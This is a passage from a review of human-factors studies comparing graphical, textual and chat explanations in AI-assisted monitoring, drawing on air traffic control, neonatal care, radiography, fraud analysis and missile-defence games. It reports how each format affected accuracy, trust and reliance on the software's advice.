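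The text added about 7.4 seconds to correcting a wrong recommendation, enough to read 29 words at an average speed, but had no reliable effect on the time to accept a right one. Participants may have skimmed the text when everything agreed and read it carefully when something looked wrong. If so, text adds less time to monitoring than its reading time multiplied by the number of labels. Chan's less welcome explanation is that people may feel they need a stronger argument to reject a recommendation that comes with reasons.

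If mistakes were rare, the text would save operators a lot of unnecessary work but wouldn't help them catch more mistakes. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the rates in the table stay the same. Operators would reject about 160 right recommendations with the indicators alone, compared with 24 when they had all the text. In both cases, they would fail to correct about two of the 10 wrong ones. In practice, the rates would probably change, because operators would check less when mistakes are rare.

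### Six graphics in a missile game

In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022) tested graphics under much greater time pressure. Their 180 participants played an online game in which they shot down missiles heading for cities. Three missiles appeared every four or five seconds, moving clouds hid part of the screen, and 30% of the missiles were harmless. With a new missile every 1.3 to 1.7 seconds on average, participants would not have had time to read even a nine-word sentence about each one.

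Each participant saw one of six graphics. They played without help, with the graphic, with an automatic aiming system that made the right decision 80% of the time, and with both. The next table shows the results for the graphic alone, with changes in percentage points compared with playing without help.

| Graphic | Level | Change in share of threatening missiles hit | Change in share of hits that were threats | Trust (1–7) |
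|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangles for threats, green shapes for harmless missiles | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3.25 |
| Numbers showing which missiles to target first | 1 | +4 | +5 | 3.72 |
| Red squares, larger and more solid for urgent threats | 2 | +7 | +1 | 4.27 |
| The path of each missile | 2 | +3 | +5 | 4.75 |
| Lines joining targets in the order the system planned to aim at them | 3 | −9 | −1 | 4.05 |
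| A graph of recent performance | 3 | 0 | +2 | 4.30 |

The most useful comparison is between the numbers and the red squares, because both showed participants which missiles to deal with first. Participants improved reliably more at avoiding harmless missiles with numbers than with squares. They seemed to improve more at hitting threats with squares, but Daronnat and colleagues report no reliable difference there. So a written symbol can work at least as well as a shape in a fast task if it is a single digit next to its target.

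This is a little surprising, because Daronnat and colleagues cite an older study of driving displays in which people responded about three times as fast to icons as to letters and numbers. Their own experiment did not measure response times, so participants may still have read the squares faster.

The lines showing the system's plan did the most harm. They may have cluttered a screen already full of moving objects. Participants also aimed by themselves in these sessions, so they may have had no use for the system's aiming plan.

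Daronnat and colleagues conclude that level 1 explanations improve performance and level 2 explanations increase trust. But only the numbers helped, not the coloured shapes, and both were level 1 graphics, so the level alone cannot explain the results. The levels are also hard to apply consistently. The numbers and the squares both showed priorities, yet the numbers counted as level 1 and the squares as level 2.

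Their other main comparison was between descriptive graphics, which inform a decision, and prescriptive ones, which guide people towards a particular choice. They write in one place that prescriptive graphics gave better support, but conclude elsewhere that descriptive ones did. The data favour descriptive graphics, because the numbers and the missile paths, both classed as descriptive, improved both measures of performance. Their account of trust when participants also had the aiming system is inconsistent too. They report in the results that participants with the coloured shapes trusted the system less than those who saw its plan, but in the discussion that the coloured-shapes group trusted it more. Workload and self-rated situation awareness did not differ reliably between the six graphics.

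### Adding chat to a display of underwater vehicles

Operators usually cannot see their underwater vehicles and receive little data from them, so they depend heavily on the display. In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) added MIRIAM, a written chat system, to a map and status table. Operators could ask about a vehicle's battery, progress or current goal, and MIRIAM also announced faults. It had no face or voice, but one participant called it "she".

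The participants were 16 engineers and developers who had worked on the original display. They watched a simulated mission at eight times its normal speed, and the experimenter paused it to ask a total of eight questions, such as how much of the mission was complete. On average, they answered 85.2% of the questions correctly, with individual scores ranging from 62.5% to 100%. They used the chat for an average of 6.3 answers and the map or table for 3.9, sometimes using both for the same answer.

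People who used the chat more frequently had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.72 after the researchers controlled for how much each person preferred to think in diagrams and spatial images. Those who relied more on the map and table had lower scores (−0.58). Robb and colleagues present this as evidence that chat can improve situation awareness compared with graphics alone.

The experiment cannot establish this because every participant had the chat, so there is no average without it for comparison. The questions also suited the chat, which could state a figure such as mission progress directly, while someone using the map had to find it. Or the most attentive participants may have both asked the chat more questions and remembered more. The results do show that people who knew the map well often still chose to ask the chat, even though it gave appropriate replies to only 79% of their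 messages.

In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) then studied how the chat should word its explanations. They showed 21 experts videos of missions in which an operator asked questions such as why the vehicle was spiralling upwards. One group saw several detailed reasons, another saw one detailed reason, and a third saw several brief reasons, such as "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix (medium confidence)".

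Participants rated how much the explanations helped them understand the vehicles. Several brief reasons averaged 5.86 out of 7, compared with 5.31 for several detailed reasons and 5.00 for a single detailed reason. Trust did not differ reliably. This is only modest evidence for short text, because each group had seven people and the study did not test what they had understood. The results also suggest that a display should list more than one possibility when the system is unsure, which for the ship operator might be "possible gun turret; possible crane".

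In a later study, *Exploring interaction with remote autonomous systems* (2019), 12 marine scientists and engineers used a prototype chat system. The results led to nine design recommendations, but the study was qualitative, so it does not establish whether chat improves awareness.

### Graphs and written summaries in intensive care

The best direct comparisons of graphics and text in monitoring come from neonatal units. The displays summarised patient data, and staff had no classifier label to accept or reject, so these experiments cannot show whether graphics or text causes over-reliance.

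In *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, Law, Freer and colleagues (2005) showed 40 doctors and nurses about 40 minutes of a baby's data as either trend graphs or text written by two experts. The text described the baby's condition without interpreting it. Staff then chose from 18 possible actions. They chose more of the appropriate actions with text and were equally fast with both formats, but most preferred the graphs.

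van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, repeated the comparison with 35 staff and added text written by a computer. The graphs showed seven measurements, including heart rate, temperature and blood pressure. Each participant judged eight cases in each format, with three minutes for each case.

Each case was scored as the share of the appropriate actions that a participant chose minus the share of the inappropriate ones that they chose. For example, someone who chose one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones scored 1/2 − 2/13, or 0.35.

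| | Trend graphs | Text by clinicians | Text by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Junior nurses' average score | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Time to first appropriate action | 73.2 s | 77.2 s | 78.8 s |

Staff did better with the clinicians' text than with the graphs, although the overall test of the three formats narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). They did about as well with the computer's text as with the graphs, even though they used similar graphs every day and had no experience with the text. Response times did not differ reliably. Junior nurses appeared to gain most from the clinicians' text, but the differences between staff groups could be due to chance.

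The clinicians' summaries may have helped partly because they left out misleading data. When a sensor falls off a baby, for example, a line on the graph can drop to zero, and staff have to recognise that nothing is wrong with the baby. But the computer program also looked for such errors, and its text did no better than the graphs, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The clinicians' summaries were also longer and more coherent than the program's, and they grouped related measurements together.

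The comparison may have favoured the clinicians' text because the three people who wrote it also decided in advance which actions were appropriate, and they may have emphasised the data that pointed to those actions. They tried to prevent this by avoiding clinical interpretation, and a computer scientist checked the text for any. But they still had to choose which changes to mention, whereas a graph shows all of them.

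These results are consistent with the theory that graphics make simple comparisons faster, because seven lines over 45 minutes require much more interpretation than two bars. A skilled writer can do some of that interpretation in advance. Computers now write far more fluently than the 2008 program did, so a new comparison might favour computer text more strongly. But a fluent summary could also hide a mistake that is visible in a graph.

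### How far results from single images carry over

The dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, by van de Merwe, includes a systematic review of 17 experiments on transparency. Transparency tended to help overall, but its effects on situation awareness, workload and performance varied with the task, the type of system and how designers had built the information into the main display. The dissertation also tested transparency in a system that steers ships away from collisions, and found effects on situation awareness and performance but not on workload. Neither result shows which format is best, because transparency can mean icons, sentences or both.

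Some findings from single images also hold in monitoring. Preferences were a poor guide in both settings, although clinicians reading X-rays preferred text and staff caring for newborns preferred graphs. In both settings, workload questionnaires did not reflect extra time, including the seven seconds that text added when Chan's participants corrected a wrong recommendation.

The value of an explanation is harder to generalize because it can depend on how busy the operator is. Chan describes a surveillance experiment in which information about the context of the software's decisions improved performance only when the task was demanding. A test with one image and no other duties could therefore underestimate the benefit, or overestimate it if busy operators never open the explanation.

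None of the monitoring experiments described here measured how long operators take to find one doubtful label among many, so they don't show whether a distinct colour speeds up that search. Chan started timing only after the participant had selected a ship, and stopped when they submitted an answer.

Chan, Daronnat and colleagues, Robb and colleagues, and van der Meulen and colleagues also did not measure clutter, although all of them changed how much appeared on the screen. The closest evidence is a comment from one of the underwater-vehicle engineers, who found some fault alerts too wordy and the updates too frequent, possibly because the mission was running at eight times its normal speed. Researchers could still calculate feature congestion from saved screenshots of these displays without recruiting participants.

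## What controllers, clinicians and other users report

An experiment can show that a display slows people down or leads them to accept wrong labels, but it may not show what is wrong with the display. People who do similar work every day can often say what information is missing and where a display gets in the way. Air traffic controllers are useful to ask because, like the ship operator, they watch many moving objects and may have to judge advice from software.

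### Two programs that direct simulated air traffic

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers said what they were thinking as they watched two programs direct traffic in a simulated sector of airspace. The programs, Hawk and Falcon, issue clearances, which are instructions to change height or heading. The paper calls the programs agents, but neither has a face or voice. The paper does not give the number of controllers and describes its findings as preliminary.

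When an aircraft was selected, the display marked the relevant aircraft, those that limit what it can safely and efficiently do. Aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart, so another aircraft is relevant if it could come closer than that to the selected one. A list in the corner showed recent clearances as text.

Hawk follows rules and chooses one clearance at a time. It marks any aircraft that might come too close to the selected one. Falcon plans the routes of several aircraft together and draws these plans as lines. It also looks for indirect effects, so if aircraft B limits A and C limits B, it treats C as relevant to A.

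Controllers found Hawk easier to interpret because it was simpler and its display showed only which aircraft mattered. Falcon's display also showed what it planned to do about them, which controllers valued but described as "a lot to interpret". A controller could check one of Hawk's choices by asking whether two aircraft might come too close, while checking one of Falcon's could mean following a chain through several aircraft. The programs differed in both their reasoning and their displays, so the study cannot show whether a less crowded display would have made Falcon easier to follow.

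Marking the relevant aircraft helped controllers diagnose mistakes. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but the controllers noted that the gap was closing at only 12 knots. At that rate, a gap of 10 nautical miles would take 25 minutes to shrink to 5. In another case, the display did not help the controllers understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation.

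The controllers often trusted the programs less because they judged that the programs fell short of good controlling. They could understand a program's behaviour and consider it safe but still distrust it because a competent controller would have acted differently. They also trusted a program less when it repeated a mistake. A clearer display may therefore lower trust in a program that performs badly.

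### How controllers check the tools they already use

Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed work in two UK operations rooms and interviewed controllers. The controllers' existing tools include software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Controllers learn from experience and colleagues which unusual cases to double-check. They also draw on their understanding of how a tool works, compare its output with that of other tools, and follow their training never to rely on tools alone.

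Operators can do much of this checking without an explanation of each result. A ship operator who knows that the classifier confuses cranes with gun turrets in haze can check those labels without a heatmap. Participants in a short experiment have little time to learn a classifier's typical errors, so researchers may overestimate how much experienced operators need explanations.

Controllers adjust their trust in colleagues in a similar way. They work more cautiously with someone new and state their intentions more explicitly, although they trust the training and testing that qualified that person. They take more shortcuts with a colleague they know well. This is some reason to doubt that a human-like face would earn controllers' trust, since a face is neither a record of good work nor a qualification.

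### When controllers want an explanation

Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries. The controllers imagined that an AI system had detected a conflict in busy airspace and suggested how to resolve it. They then considered 11 situations in which they might want an explanation, including these six:

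| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation, of 8 |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 |
| Justifying a decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the AI system | 6 |
| Finding out why similar conflicts led to different advice | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 |
| Agreeing with the advice | 1, only on request |

The controllers tended to rank safety as the most important situation and reports and communication with supervisors as the least important, though the differences in rank were not statistically significant. A survey that asked only whether controllers wanted explanations could therefore show strong demand that was mostly for use in paperwork.

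Five of the eight also said they would not need an explanation when they doubted a new system. One thought that distrust would make them sceptical of any explanation it gave. It is more worrying that controllers seldom want explanations when they agree with the advice, because a controller who makes the same mistake as the system may never open an explanation that could reveal it.

During live traffic, the controllers wanted short messages they could switch on and off. One suggested a "Why?" button that would display text or highlight the relevant traffic on the radar. Another said keywords would be enough. One preferred text or pictures to audio because speech can be misheard or unclear. This objection also applies to a speaking agent in a noisy control room. For reviewing events afterwards, they wanted more detail, including pictures and radar replays.

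In a simulation, experienced controllers also preferred less explanation. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested three displays with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed a way to resolve each conflict. The plain display showed the new routes and the instructions for each aircraft. The second added a heatmap with safe routes in green and conflicts in red. The third was a storyboard that showed the solution step by step, a less efficient alternative, and what to do if the controller acted late.

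All 11 experts preferred the plain display, as did six of the students. Three students preferred the heatmap and one the storyboard. Experts said the plain display was easier to understand and let them decide faster. Controllers warned that the heatmap could hide important information on the radar, but students liked its colours and the freedom to choose their own route. The heatmap also let users consider factors the algorithm might not, such as bad weather.

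The experts may have preferred the plain display partly because it resembled tools they already used. That display was also graphical, so they rejected only the extra graphics. Trust ratings did not differ reliably among the three displays. Participants dealt with one conflict at a time, and clutter would probably be a bigger problem for a controller managing a whole sector.

*Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes two field studies with a total of 35 working controllers. The software presented its advice as a simple line showing the new heading, a more detailed diagram, or the diagram with text. Fennedy and colleagues report that outcomes such as acceptance and workload were affected by how closely the advice matched the controllers' own way of working, but not, overall, by the choice of display. Similarly, reactions to Hawk and Falcon depended heavily on whether the controllers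 would have done the same.

### Radiographers and heatmaps that miss

*Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 UK radiographers with extra training in writing diagnoses. Each examined 18 sets of X-rays of hands, arms or shoulders. They first made their own diagnosis and marked any abnormality. Next they saw a Grad-CAM heatmap for each image, and then the AI system's verdict of normal or abnormal. They rated their trust from 0 to 5 after each heatmap and again after the verdict.

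| Agreement with the AI system | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, for 144 judgements in which the radiographer saw an abnormality | 32 (22%) | 46 (32%) | 66 (46%) |
| Verdict, for 216 judgements | 147 (68%) | 46 (21%) | 23 (11%) |

The radiographers trusted the system more when they agreed with it. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.58 for heatmaps and 0.37 for verdicts, if higher numbers mean more agreement. Rainey and colleagues conclude that heatmaps must locate abnormalities accurately to promote appropriate trust.

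These correlations do not show that agreement caused the trust, since someone who already trusted the system might have judged a vague heatmap more generously. The heatmap always came before the verdict, which could also explain its stronger correlation. The paper bases that correlation on 645 ratings, although it counts only 144 judgements in which a radiographer had marked an abnormality to compare with the heatmap.

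The study also does not show whether trust was calibrated. The researchers had no independent diagnosis, so they treated the radiographers' most common answer as correct. If the system and the radiographers had made the same mistake, the researchers would have counted it as a success, and the radiographers would probably have trusted the system more.

Trust also did not correlate reliably with radiographers' willingness to change their diagnosis. They said they would change it in only 2 of 216 judgements, might change it in 35, and would keep it in 179. These radiographers were confident in their own reading of the X-rays, so the results may not apply well to an operator who has to identify a ship in fog.

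### Fraud and cyber-security analysts

Fraud analysts do similar work to the ship operator, deciding whether to act on a classifier's risk score. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases included real financial transactions and public data on subjects such as credit and maternal health. The display showed the score, a bar chart of the facts that raised or lowered it, and written reasons derived from the same calculation. In some cases, participants saw no explanation.

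The length of each bar was a Shapley value, which divides a score between the facts behind it. Suppose a typical payment has a fraud score of 10. A large amount alone raises it to 30, a new device alone raises it to 20, and both together raise it to 60. The large amount adds 20 points without the new device and 40 with it, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. The new device adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The two values add up to the full rise of 50 points. The researchers compared eight versions of the method, which differed in what the software substituted for a missing fact.

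None of the versions made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. A researcher who only interviewed these analysts could easily conclude that the explanations had helped. Common computational measures, including faithfulness, were poor predictors of which explanations people found clear. Every explanation combined bars with text, so it is unclear from the experiment which format raised confidence.

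Cyber-security analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks, often under time pressure. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports interviews and field notes on an AI companion that helped them. One analyst said it reduced boring procedural work and left more time for analysis. Another said they would need to see how it reached its conclusions to trust it more. When the companion was offline for maintenance, three analysts asked when it would be back. This is good evidence that they found it useful, but they might have missed it just as much if it sometimes misled them.

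*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, identifies three main barriers to security analysts using explanations. The explanations fit poorly with existing tools, do not use the concepts analysts work with, and slow down live investigations. Fennedy and colleagues report a similar complaint from controllers about bar charts of the factors behind take-off delays. The controllers preferred one of the three charts but criticised all of them for not showing why the factors mattered to their work.

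The survey suggests that language models could translate such charts into analysts' terms. The ship operator might then see "possible gun turret" instead of "strong activation in the forward region", though the translation might not be faithful.

### Which explanations people choose

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) studied which explanations people without technical knowledge prefer. They collected 4,970 responses from 455 online workers. Each question showed an item, a classifier's label and two explanations, and the worker chose the better explanation. The classifiers labelled small photographs, tweets (by mood), spoken words and heartbeat recordings.

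Five of the six methods marked parts of the item. Grad-CAM++ drew a heatmap, and saliency maps marked the individual points that most affected the score. SHAP used Shapley values. LIME fitted a simple model to how the classifier's output changed as the item changed, and Anchor looked for parts that were enough to produce the label. The sixth method showed similar items from the training data.

| Method | Images | Text | Audio | Heartbeats |
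|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| Saliency maps | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |

The percentages show how often workers chose a method when it was one of the two options. A dash means the researchers did not test the method on that kind of data. Workers clearly preferred examples for every kind of data except text, where the most similar tweets could seem unrelated to the original. LIME did best for text by marking the words that made a tweet positive or negative. The survey did not include written reasons or human-like agents, so it cannot show whether people prefer pictures to either.

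Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that people dislike heatmaps and similar methods partly because these can highlight things a person would ignore. For a photograph of an aeroplane, the highlighted area might be the sky. If the classifier did rely on the sky, people could rate the explanation poorly for revealing a weakness. The popularity of examples is also a poor guide to how well they expose mistakes, since examples did worse than heatmaps in the baggage-screening experiment.

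People may also like an explanation more if they can control how much of it they see. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) had 24 people try mock-up explanations for a bird classifier. One version had a slider that hid less important details. Another linked parts of the bird to their names when the user pointed at them. A third let users edit the bird, for example by changing its wing colour, and see how the label and explanation changed.

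Eighteen people liked the pointing version, and participants found it the easiest for connecting areas of the picture with what they represented. A ship display could similarly name the gun turret only when the operator points at it, which would add text without permanently cluttering the screen. Twelve people found the editing version overwhelming, partly because six editable features gave 64 possible birds, but six people used it to correct a misunderstanding of the basic explanation.

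Some preference surveys cover systems that respondents have never used. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) surveyed people about a proposed classifier of patients' reviews. Explanations combining text with visuals or keywords were the most popular choice, at 45%, but 85% of respondents had never used a similar tool. Their answers could help a designer choose a first prototype, but their preferences may change after they read hundreds of explanations.

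### Why preferences can differ from performance

Half of the participants in Ingram and colleagues' first experiment preferred the bar graph, but it did not help them choose which labels to keep. Clinicians in Kayser and colleagues' study preferred text to heatmaps but caught fewer wrong suggestions when using text. However, the LSAT experiment showed that preferences are not always misleading.

A likely reason for the gap is that people can tell whether a display is easy to use, but accepting a wrong label feels the same as accepting a right one. Suppose a ship operator sees ten wrong labels in a month, rejects six and accepts four, but later learns about only one of those four mistakes. The operator remembers rejecting six wrong labels and accepting one, a success rate of 86%, when the true rate is 60%. With a worse display, the operator might reject four and accept six, and again learn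 about only one mistake. The remembered rate would fall to 80%, but the true rate would fall to 40%.

Interviews are much better for finding the cause of a problem. Hurter and colleagues could not have learned from a low d′ that the heatmap could hide information on the radar, nor could Procter and colleagues have learned from one that Hawk gave too much weight to a slow catch-up. Researchers could combine the two methods by including labels they know are wrong, measuring how many the operator accepts, and then asking about those cases. An operator might explain, for example, that the heatmap covered the lifeboats or that the written reason sounded too certain to question.
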